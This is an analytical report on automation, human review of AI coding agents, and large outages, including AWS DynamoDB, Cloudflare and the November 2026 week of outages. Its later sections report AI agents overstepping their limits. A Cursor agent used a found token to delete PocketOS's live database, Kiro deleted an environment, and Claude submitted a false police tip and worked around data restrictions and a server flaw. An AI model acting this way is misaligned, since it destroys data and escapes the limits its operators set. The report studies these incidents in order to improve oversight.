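In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that poor human review is a reason to design it better rather than rely on it less. They summarize the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". Current products, they say, wear reviewers down by making them approve one action after another, read long records that agents produce faster than anyone can follow, and do their own work at the same time. Like Bainbridge, they add that people who stop doing a task gradually lose the knowledge they need to check it.

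They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, training may produce more such plans, which are harder to review well. They give no evidence that this has happened with coding agents, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat every approval as a considered judgement. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about software that learns from a user's past decisions. About a third of their survey respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

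Some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose change how a reviewer makes each decision. The reviewer could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. Other remedies reduce the number of decisions. A team can decide in advance what the agent may do alone, have software check anything that doesn't require judgement, and group related actions so that a person reviews them together.

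The remaining remedies are up to the employer. Reviewers would take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks, train to spot agents' errors, and regularly do the work without AI. They would have the expertise to judge the agent's work, no personal gain from approving it, and no output targets that penalize them for taking time. The employer would also measure how well they review, for example by checking whether they spend longer on more complex requests. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

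The proposals draw on research into other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on people supervising coding agents. Other studies indirectly support some of the proposals. Users reject far more plans than single commands, which fits the idea of reviewing related actions together. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who looked at before-and-after comparisons of the code were less likely to approve several sensitive kinds of action without checking them closely, though these developers may have been more careful to begin with.

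Reducing the number of requests did not help in Yan's experiment. One group of 35 people set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then received about 11 requests each, compared with 18 for people who were asked about every action. But they blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for the other group. Most of the overreaching actions that got through did so because a participant approved them when asked. Yan recruited some people directly into the group that set rules instead of assigning them at random, but the result counts against the idea that people automatically judge requests more carefully when they receive fewer.

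The content of approval requests may matter more than their number. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 developers and surveyed 115, recommend showing whether an action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings for actions that can't. They also recommend letting users refuse a whole approach as well as a single action. One developer they interviewed had refused several requests, and the agent then continued another way without asking. The developer could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A user who clicks "deny" might mean "do not read my password file" or "do not do anything that needs my password", and the button does not distinguish between the two.

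Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. In the usage data, experienced users interrupt more, which may be a useful adaptation. But people also seem to be adapting by checking less. The approval rate that Anthropic reported rose from 93% in March to 97% in August, and the share of users with standing permissions was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

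One proposed remedy is to plant known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call "canaries", in the agent's work and count how many a team's reviewers catch. Anthropic's experiment did this once per tester. If a team planted 40 over several months and its reviewers caught six, it would know that they were missing most of the dangerous requests, and could try a different kind of prompt or a shorter shift and count again. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that failed on purpose, but some loss of trust might be an improvement when people approve 97% of a coding agent's requests.

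## What pushes organisations to automate, and what holds them back?

Organisations automate operations because they have more machines than their staff can look after, faults that do damage before anyone can react, wages to pay and rivals to keep up with. These reasons have little to do with how well people supervise machines. The main obstacles are cost, legal duties and disagreement about who should take the blame when an automated system fails.

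### Sources of pressure

Manual work grows with the number of machines. Suppose each server needs half an hour of an operator's time a month, which is six hours a year. An operator who works 1,700 hours a year can look after about 280 servers, so a company with 100,000 servers needs about 350 operators. If software does 95% of the work, the company needs about 18 operators.

Some faults also do their damage too quickly for a person to help. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.99% of the time, the service can be down for about 53 minutes a year. At 99.999%, it can be down for about five. An operator who needs five minutes to wake up, log in and read the first graph would use up that smaller allowance in a single incident, so the company has to automate the first response or promise less availability.

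Wages are the most obvious saving from automation, but they can be small next to the cost of a failure. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, cites New Relic's estimate that a high-impact outage costs $1.85 million an hour on average. New Relic sells monitoring software, so it benefits from a high figure. Even at a quarter of that rate, a four-hour outage would cost about as much as paying a dozen operators $150,000 each for a year. A company that cuts its staff and then has one more long outage a year may have saved nothing.

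Competition discourages organisations from waiting for proof that a new kind of automation works. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, describes a balance between the risk of untested software and the risk of falling behind, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. Goldstein (2026), a former Pentagon official, argues in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that company leaders have asked their technology teams for more AI and rewarded speed over stability. Goldstein cites a KPMG survey in which 62% of American technology leaders said that pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply had forced trade-offs in areas including security.

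Each operator error adds to the pressure to automate. After an outage, the team usually lists repairs, and a script to perform the failed step is an attractive option because it takes little work to write and removes the risk that a tired person might confuse two server names. The team seldom knows how often someone doing the step by hand noticed something odd and stopped, because nobody recorded those occasions. It therefore has a reason to add a script after each failure but little reason to remove one. If the script later fails, the team usually adds a second script to check the first.

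### The automation loop

Companies tend to use the spare capacity that automation creates. Let H be the hours of work that the operators can do in a year, r the hours of work that each machine generates, and a the share of that work that software does. The largest number of machines the operators can run is

N = H / [r × (1 − a)]

Ten operators have about 17,000 working hours a year between them. If each machine needs six hours of work a year, they can run about 2,800 machines by hand, 28,000 if software does 90% of the work, and 280,000 if it does 99%. A company that has grown to 280,000 machines with ten operators cannot go back to manual work, because it would need about 1,000 operators.

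The growth that automation makes possible can also increase r. Ten services form 45 pairs, and a hundred services form 4,950. If one pair in a hundred interferes in some new way each year, ten services produce a new problem about every two years, while a hundred produce about 50 a year, or 11 times as many per service. To manage with the same staff, the company has to automate a larger share of the work, and the new programs can themselves interfere with the rest of the system.

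Engineers can resist this loop. Most services exchange data with only a few others, and careful design can keep it that way. A company can also use the hours it saves to simplify the system. But customers are far more likely to notice new features than a simpler system. Google has already repeated the loop with AI, as it is giving AI agents operational work on systems that AI has made much more complex.

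### IBM's autonomic computing programme

IBM made this argument famous in 2001, when Paul Horn, its head of research, warned in the manifesto *Autonomic Computing* that computer systems were becoming too complex for the people who ran them. Horn quoted an estimate that supporting a billion people and millions of businesses online would take more than 200 million technical workers. He argued that training more administrators would not be enough, because the complexity was exceeding human ability. He proposed building computers that managed themselves, much as the autonomic nervous system regulates the heartbeat without conscious thought.

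In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), the IBM researchers Kephart and Chess described systems that would configure, tune and repair themselves, and defend themselves against attacks, according to goals set by administrators. Each part of a system would have an "autonomic manager", a program that takes over the operator's work of monitoring the part, analysing the readings, planning a change and carrying it out.

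Kephart and Chess expected automation to come gradually. Software would first collect information for administrators, then advise them, then make minor decisions, until people made only occasional decisions about general aims. They thought an administrator could still make the mistake of giving the system the wrong goal, so they wanted systems to protect themselves from goals that were inconsistent, dangerous or impossible to meet.

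Companies have since built many of the parts. Kephart and Chess had complained that databases came with hundreds of settings that few people knew how to tune. From 2006, IBM's DB2 database could adjust its own use of memory. Cloud services now add servers when demand rises. Kubernetes, a program that Google released in 2014, repeatedly compares what is running with what the operator asked for and starts replacements for anything missing. But operators still write detailed configurations rather than just stating general aims, and they still repair what automatic recovery cannot.

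Horn's forecast is hard to test because automation spread as systems grew. Billions of people are now online with nowhere near the number of administrators Horn predicted. This supports Horn's view that manual administration could not have kept up, but not the hope that automation would free people from complexity. Companies used automation to build larger systems, and they now make the same case for AI agents. IBM had a commercial interest in the argument, because it sold both complicated products and the software to manage them. Making the products simpler would also have reduced the work.

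### Google's limit on repetitive work

Google used similar reasoning to set a rule for how operators spend their time. *Eliminating Toil*, a chapter in the 2016 edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, defines "toil" as manual, repetitive work that a machine could do and that has no lasting value and grows in step with the service. Google aims to keep toil below half of each operator's time, and its operators reported an average of about a third. Without this limit, manual work would grow with the service until operators had no time to automate it.

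Another chapter, *The Evolution of Automation at Google*, describes how engineers moved the databases behind Google's advertising onto Borg, the company's system for assigning programs to machines. Borg removed much of the work of looking after individual machines, but it also moved programs between machines, as often as once or twice a week. Each time it moved a main database, someone had to switch over to a copy by hand, which took 30 to 90 minutes. The service's availability target required each switch to take less than 30 seconds.

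No human procedure could switch databases fast enough, so the engineers wrote a program that did it within 30 seconds in 95% of cases. Routine operating work on the databases eventually fell by 95%. The team clearly gained from automating, but once it had adopted Borg, it could no longer switch databases by hand.

### Finding and fixing security flaws in 2026

AI has made it much easier to find security flaws, but people have not kept up in fixing them. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the most advanced AI models found thousands of vulnerabilities within a few months. Operators therefore have to install fixes more often, with less time to prepare each one. In November 2026 Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities, according to Goldstein, and in October Apple fixed more than 300 in a single release.

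These totals overstate the work for any one operator, who runs only some of the affected software. Microsoft also bundles its Windows fixes into monthly updates, so an operator does not install each fix separately. But this makes it harder to reject one that breaks something.

Attackers exploit only a small share of known vulnerabilities, but nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones they will choose, so operators can't be sure which fixes can wait.

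A flaw stays open until a maintainer confirms it, writes a fix and releases it, and an operator installs the fix. Operators were already behind on installing fixes before the recent surge in discoveries, as Verizon's figures on unrepaired vulnerabilities showed.

One response is to hire more people. Bank of America used 1,000 contractors and 3,000 of its own staff to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). Testing each patch still takes time. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams cannot always test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit the known flaws in the meantime.

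Operators used to reduce this risk by waiting. Goldstein, who once ran technology for the city of Chicago, routinely let patches "bake in" while other organisations found out whether they broke anything. Suppose a patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage if an operator installs it at once, but a 0.2% chance after two weeks. Suppose also that a break-in would do ten times as much damage as an outage. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during those two weeks is below 0.08%, or one in 1,250. Waiting was reasonable when attackers took months to exploit a new flaw, but Goldstein reports that they were exploiting recent flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites, within days.

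Waiting also works only if other organisations install the patch first. If every organisation waited two weeks, they would all install it at the same time, knowing no more about its faults than on the first day.

The other response is to give machines more of the work. In April, Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, described the industry as moving from human-led defence, to defence in which people approve what machines do, and then to AI-led defence overseen by people. The Next Web reports that agents at Google now do routine security work without a person approving every action. This is a move from level 5 to level 6 or above on the ten-level scale. Google sells security services, and deSouza was describing a strategy, so his statement is better evidence of where the industry is heading than of how well the method works.

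Organisations can automate more of the patching and still have a person decide when to install each patch. Jeff Collins, who runs the technology company WanAware, told Forlini that AI finds vulnerabilities "at machine speed" while testing and deployment remain at human speed. Faster automatic tests would help narrow that gap.

The pressure may also ease. Steinhauer expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems, but Goldstein expects it to keep climbing as AI models search more systems. Steinhauer's forecast makes sense for old code that nobody is changing, since each repair leaves fewer flaws to find. But companies keep writing new code, increasingly with AI, and that code will contain new flaws.

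### The outages of 12 to 17 November 2026

Several large organisations had outages in the same week in November, and many people blamed hurried patching. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, listed nine incidents. Reporters did not attribute any of them to an attack. The causes below include those that the companies and officials gave later.

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause | Link to security patching |
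|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | A hidden defect in network servers, exposed by heavy load | None in the stated cause |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Incompatible routers | None in the stated cause |
| 13 November | Workday | A backup site wrote to live databases | None in the stated cause |
| 13 November | Anthropic | None found | Unknown |
| 16 November | United Airlines | None found | Unknown |
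| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | Claimed by others |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Systems failed to restart after patching | Confirmed by an official |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update | Unknown |
| 17 November | Marriott | None found | Unknown |

The NSA, an American intelligence agency, is the clearest case. It advised organisations in October to install critical patches for PHP, and in November its own internal network for classified information was disrupted for three days. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said that patching had caused some systems "to not come back up" (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*).

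It is less certain that haste was to blame. The NSA described the work as "scheduled routine maintenance", and it took place weeks after the agency's advice to others. It is also not settled that AI found the flaw. Goldstein writes that AI helped to find the PHP flaws, but Matishak reported during the outage that this was still unknown (*NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, 2026).

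The evidence about the banks is mixed. JPMorgan blamed a software bug in its on-site hardware. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the banking outages to botched patches, and the *Washington Sun* reported that bank chiefs had told Congress the same. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) presented the newspaper's report as an admission, though the report relied on unnamed sources.

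Stronger evidence came on 24 November, when Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly attributed recent banking glitches to real-time security patching prompted by AI (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan can speak with authority about Bank of America, but not about JPMorgan's systems. Both banks' explanations could be right, since a patch can introduce a bug or expose an old one.

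Microsoft's outage has the fullest explanation. It lasted almost 24 hours, from the afternoon of 12 November (UTC) to the next afternoon, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. In its final report, dated 20 November, Microsoft (2026) blamed a latent Windows defect in a configuration specific to its email service. The defect appeared only when three ordinary conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had moved Teams chat traffic on to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak.

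The defect dated from July. Microsoft's tests had missed it because they ran mostly on older hardware, according to *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage* (Noureen, 2026), which summarises the preliminary report. A fault that went unnoticed for months fits Reason's idea of a latent condition much better than the story of a rushed fix, though an indirect link to patching is possible, since planned maintenance can include it.

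The FAA's outage stopped most departures from American airports for almost five hours and disrupted more than 18,000 flights over three days (The Straits Times, *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*, 2026). On 30 November L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, said that two types of router were incompatible and that replacing a copper circuit with fibre had made the problem worse. The network then had more messages than it could handle (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise says that its device on the network worked as L3Harris had configured it (Burke, *L3Harris Technologies*, 2026). The companies dispute who was responsible, but neither blames a security patch.

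Officials' general statements do not establish what caused the remaining outages. On 17 November Clayton said the authorities believed the disruptions happened because companies were patching on a "much larger scale", according to Deutscher. *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the next day Clayton told a House committee the outages were separate and associated with "maintenance and technical changes". That second description could include a new router or a test of a backup site. Hurried patching is therefore a plausible cause of some of the outages, but a poor explanation for the week as a whole.

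Most of the incidents with a known cause involved a change to a live system. If the chance of a serious mistake per change stays the same, an organisation that makes twice as many changes will have twice as many outages from them. AI-driven patching could therefore cause more outages in future even if it caused few of these. Nick Andersen, the acting head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, suggested that the large number of AI-found flaws might have distracted organisations from preparing for all kinds of failure, according to *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026).

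### Cost and legal duties

Cost can slow automation as well as encourage it. Banks are growing frustrated with what AI companies charge to protect them against AI-powered threats. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, compared paying for this protection to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026). Lower prices would remove this objection.

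The law could hold back automation for longer. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system. Under a separate article, organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

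These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but in June the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

Even then, the duties will cover only part of software operations. The Act's list includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, but the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. An agent that only patches security flaws may therefore be exempt. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones.

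Article 14 calls for oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. It does not require a person to approve every action, so good monitoring and a way to stop the agent might be enough in some cases. Gardhouse and colleagues still consider the Act's approach ill-suited to agents, because companies build them to work largely on their own.

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight the policies assume. The policies may then do harm, because an agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by pointing to a safeguard that does not work. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed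 oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead.

Green was writing about governments' use of algorithms in decisions such as who gets bail, but much of the objection also applies to operators. Under Article 14, overseers are supposed to stay aware of automation bias, yet Skitka found that telling students to verify every instruction did not reduce their errors. The objection is weaker against the requirement for a way to stop the system. A company can rehearse a shutdown and measure how long it takes, though someone still has to notice that the system needs stopping.

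### Who takes the blame

Liability should make a company cautious about agents whose actions it cannot predict, but only if it would have to pay for the damage they cause. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product from 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury, property damage or loss of personal data can then claim compensation from the maker of defective software without proving negligence. The directive does not cover a business that loses a day's trade, so that business has to rely on its contract. Cloud contracts often limit compensation to a credit on the bill.

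Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Elish's term compares a human operator who absorbs the blame, and so protects the technology's reputation, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused on the pilots' errors although the automation had helped create the conditions for them.

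A person who approves an agent's commands is in a similar position. They may not be able to tell from the prompt what a command will affect, but the log will record that they clicked "approve". This gives a company a reason to keep approval prompts even if they stop few dangerous commands. According to The Next Web, IBM has warned that keeping a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". If so, companies that fear liability may keep up the appearance of human control while the machine makes most of the decisions.

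Brandwine, at Amazon, proposes separating accountability from approval. He argues that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions soon do it badly. Under what he calls "accountability end to end", the person who deploys an agent doesn't approve each step but remains responsible for the results, such as an outage caused by a script the agent wrote and ran. Each agent has its own identity, so the log records that the agent acted on behalf of a particular employee, not that the employee acted directly.

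Amazon also limits what agents can do. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and software generates narrower permissions for each task. Brandwine also warns that an agent can fixate on a harmful method. An agent asked to upgrade a database may try to delete and recreate it, and if it lacks permission, it may look for another way to delete it. Agents don't fear losing their jobs or going to prison, so such threats can influence only the people who deploy them.

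The proposal avoids much of Green's objection because it does not depend on a person catching each bad action. The deployer also has more control than the approver, being able to choose the task, restrict the permissions or decide not to use an agent. But an employee whose manager expects everyone to use agents may have little choice, and could become a moral crumple zone too. Accountability would be fairer if it extended to the managers who set those expectations and to the teams that build the agents and their limits.

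Holding one deployer responsible also becomes harder when agents from several organisations interact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that such interactions can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. If two companies' agents each follow their own rules but together overload a shared service, the logs may show what each agent did and for whom, without showing that either deployer could have prevented the outage.

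## What new failures does automation bring?

Automating a task removes the slips operators make by hand, but leaves the system open to errors by the automation's designers. Bainbridge warned that these errors can be a major source of trouble. A design error is usually harder to see than a slip, because it can sit in a program for years until the right conditions trigger it. It also repeats wherever the program runs, and it can do damage faster than anyone can react.

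### Many small errors or one large one

Suppose an operator sets up 1,000 servers by hand, with a 0.1% chance of getting each one wrong. On average, one server will be wrong. If a script with a 0.1% chance of containing a serious error does the job, the average is also one, but there is a 99.9% chance that every server will be right and a 0.1% chance that every server will be wrong.

Spare machines protect a service much better against independent errors than against a shared one. Suppose a service runs on three servers and needs only one. If an operator changes each server separately, with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disabling it, the chance of losing all three is 0.001³, or one in a billion. If a script makes the same change to all three and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance of losing all three is one in a thousand. Real cases fall in between, since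 an operator who misunderstands an instruction may get all three servers wrong in the same way.

Because automation works quickly, an error can reach more servers before anyone notices it. If an operator changes one server a minute and notices a fault after ten minutes, ten servers have it. A program that changes 100 servers a second will have spread it to 60,000 in that time. However, correcting a script fixes it for every future use, whereas an operator who has learned from a mistake can still repeat it.

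### The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and many other AWS services depend on it. Programs find it through DNS, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which software constantly updates as AWS adds machines and others fail.

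Two kinds of program did this work. A "Planner" regularly wrote a new plan of which addresses to list, and an "Enactor" applied the plan to each of the service's names in turn. AWS ran three independent Enactors in separate zones, so that updates would continue if one zone failed. Each Enactor checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It then usually finished quickly, but on the night of 19 October one Enactor was unusually slow:

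| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Main DynamoDB record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that its plan is newer than the last one, then gets held up | | Lists working addresses |
| 2 | Still retrying | Applies a much newer plan everywhere | Follows the newest plan |
| 3 | Writes its old plan over the new one | Starts deleting out-of-date plans | Follows the old plan |
| 4 | | Deletes the old plan | Empty |

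At 11:48 pm Pacific time, the name that programs used to reach DynamoDB in Northern Virginia stopped pointing to an address. Deleting a plan that was in use also left the records in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply another plan. The automation could not repair its own error, and operators had to correct it by hand.

This was a race condition, like the two processes adding to one counter. The age check gave the right answer when it ran, and the deleted plan was out of date. The designers could have prevented the failure by repeating the age check as part of each write, or by making it impossible to delete a plan in use. The spare Enactors protected the service against losing a zone, but the race could happen only because two of them were working at once.

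AWS called in its engineers immediately. They traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 am and restored all the records by 2:25 am, but the disruption lasted until 2:20 pm. More than four-fifths of the disruption came after they fixed the original fault, because other automated systems had fallen behind or started to make things worse.

The first of these was in EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. Its management software must check in with every physical server every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it, and it can start new virtual machines only on servers with a lease. The checks relied on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no procedure for this situation. After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work at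 4:14 am and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 am every server had a lease again.

A backlog of network settings then left new virtual machines without working connections, and automatic health checks began to fail on healthy equipment. This is a gray failure in reverse, because the monitor reported a fault that users would not have found. The checks kept removing healthy machines from service and putting them back. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am, and engineers ended it at 9:36 am by turning off the automatic removal. They turned it back on at 2:09 pm.

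AWS's customer support site moved to another region as designed, but it still locked out legitimate users until 2:40 am. The site could bypass a system for account data if that system did not respond, but the system responded with invalid data instead.

AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against wrong plans. It also promised to test the recovery process that had jammed at EC2, and to limit how much capacity a load balancer (which spreads requests over servers) can remove when health checks fail.

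"Automation failure" describes the AWS failure much better than "operator error", since AWS mentions no operator's action that set it off. People did, however, design the automation and repair the damage.

### An oversized file at Cloudflare

A month later, on 18 November 2025, an operator's deliberate change caused automation elsewhere to fail. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks and unwanted bots. A program generates a file of traits that help recognise bots and sends it to every machine in the network every few minutes. The file usually lists about 60 traits, and the software that reads it allowed no more than 200.

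According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed a database's permissions at 11:05 UTC to make its access controls more precise. The program that generated the file queried this database for a list of columns without specifying which part of the database to search. Before the change, the query returned only the columns the program needed. Afterwards it also returned duplicates, which pushed the file past the limit. Software that received the file crashed, and visitors to Cloudflare customers' sites saw error pages.

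The engineers were introducing the permission change gradually, which is normally a good precaution, but the file went everywhere at once. The gradual change also made the fault harder to diagnose. Every five minutes the database produced a new file, which was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed. The engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time.

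An automated test detected the errors at 11:31, three minutes after they began, and engineers started investigating a minute later. They needed nearly three hours, until 14:30, to replace the file with an earlier version and get most traffic moving again. An older version of the software failed less visibly. Instead of crashing, it gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors.

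The engineers had a good reason to change the permissions and could hardly have foreseen the effect on a file for recognising bots, so the change was an operator error only in the broad sense that it contributed to the failure. Cloudflare had trusted the file without checking it because its own program wrote it. It now plans to check such files as strictly as customer input, and is adding more switches that can turn off a feature everywhere at once.

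### The deletion of PocketOS's database

Unlike the programs at AWS and Cloudflare, AI agents can choose actions that nobody wrote into them. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that sells booking software to car rental companies. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token (a kind of password for programs) in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single command. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine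 seconds. It also erased the volume's backups.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. Crane blames Railway for giving every token full powers. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and lists narrower kinds of token that already existed. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make the choice clear and that the easiest path produced a token with too much power.

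Railway also let deletion commands sent directly by a program take effect at once, while someone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since given both the same 48 hours. This delay would help with either a careless agent or a careful person, and Railway does not need to tell them apart.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. PocketOS could find no recent backup, so it restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster.

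When Crane asked the agent to explain its actions, it listed rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. Text that a model generates afterwards is weak evidence of why it acted. The list quotes one of the agent's instructions, which prohibited destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. As quoted, that rule did not literally cover deleting a database. Whether or not the rule applied, Crane seems right that written instructions are only advisory and that the hosting service has to enforce limits.

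Leaving a powerful token where the agent could read it was an operator error, but that term doesn't cover the agent's behavior, which was the most unusual part of the incident. The agent lacked the right login and looked for another way in, whereas an ordinary script would have stopped with an error message. Railway's design then let that one bad decision cause an immediate loss.

### Kiro and the outages at Amazon's shop

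Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about a smaller incident in December 2025. It involved Kiro, an AI coding agent that AWS makes and sells, and Cost Explorer, a service that shows AWS customers their spending. The newspaper's report relied on four people familiar with the matter, and Amazon published a rebuttal the next day.

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error: a wrongly configured role gave an engineer too many permissions |
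| Missing check | A second person's approval, which is normally required | Correct access controls |
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Other incidents | A second disruption involving an AI tool | None at AWS |

The accounts of the cause are compatible, because Amazon does not address whether Kiro deleted the environment in its rebuttal, and the newspaper also reported that the company's AI tools received the same permissions as the operators using them. An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the second disruption took place elsewhere in Amazon. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper identifies who noticed or repaired the Cost Explorer failure.

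Amazon argues that the same deletion could have happened with any tool, or by hand. Any tool or person with Kiro's permissions could have deleted the environment, but an ordinary script deletes only what someone has told it to delete, whereas an agent can fixate on deletion, as Brandwine warned. Kiro was able to delete the environment because of "user error", but that doesn't explain why it attempted the deletion. Amazon has since made review by a colleague mandatory for access to live systems.

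In March 2026 the dispute extended to Amazon's shopping site, which had been down for nearly six hours that month. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents. The note said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for such changes. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers using AI tools.

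Other reports suggest that Amazon did tighten its reviews in some form. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites documents obtained by CNBC in which a senior vice-president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers needed two reviews before changing any of 335 important systems. It remains disputed whether Amazon required senior engineers to review AI-assisted changes in particular.

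Amazon says that only one of the shop's incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. This was an operator error, specifically a mistake. It also resembles automation bias, though Amazon does not say whether the engineer had better evidence. Amazon also says its systems let the error spread further than they should have, so a guardrail was missing too.

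### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 an AI model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages was on the police site, and the model filled in a form there saying it might have information about a case.

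The site's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Ava Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover it. The tip caused no errors, interrupted nobody and did so little harm that there was almost nothing to notice, whereas customers notice at once when a database vanishes. A more convincing tip might have wasted detectives' time for weeks.

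Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar cases, in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases minimal. Most of them involved what it calls "persistence", in which the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. The company is changing its training to make this less likely.

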